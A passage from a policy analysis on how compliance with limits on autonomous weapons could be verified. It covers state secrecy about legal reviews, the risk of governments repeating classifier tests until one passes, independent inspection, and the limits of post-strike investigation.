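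The December draft does not require states to share this information. It encourages them to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. It also calls for "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. Before the final report was adopted, Türkiye said that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Under such arrangements, other states would largely have to rely on each state's assurance that its own weapon had met a numerical limit.

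Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because an enemy that knew which clues a weapon relied on could imitate them at civilian sites. But secrecy could also hide a poor test, such as one that used mostly tanks or covered only places where military objectives were common.

A government could also repeat a test until its weapon passed. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate has only about a 5% chance of classifying 300 civilian substations without an error. If the government runs the test up to 20 times, with new substations each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 63%. An outsider who saw only the successful result would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

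Independent inspectors could prevent this by testing the army's weapon on sites they chose and whose status they knew, recording every attempt, and publishing the results without revealing the software. This could work well for a camera that identifies tanks. It would be much harder for systems that use intercepted messages or stolen delivery records to work out who uses a warehouse, which are the systems with the best chance of judging dual-use objects correctly. The inspectors would need realistic intelligence for every test site, and the army would be reluctant to show them its own.

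Investigations after a strike would provide only some of the missing information. Investigators might establish that a destroyed substation had served only homes, but they usually couldn't tell from the wreckage whether an autonomous weapon had selected it or an officer had entered its coordinates. The mistake would count toward a limit on autonomous weapons only if the weapon had selected the target. The army's targeting records could show which had happened, if the army had kept them and was willing to release them. Traceability, one of the requirements that states removed in September, would have given outsiders a reason to expect such records to exist.
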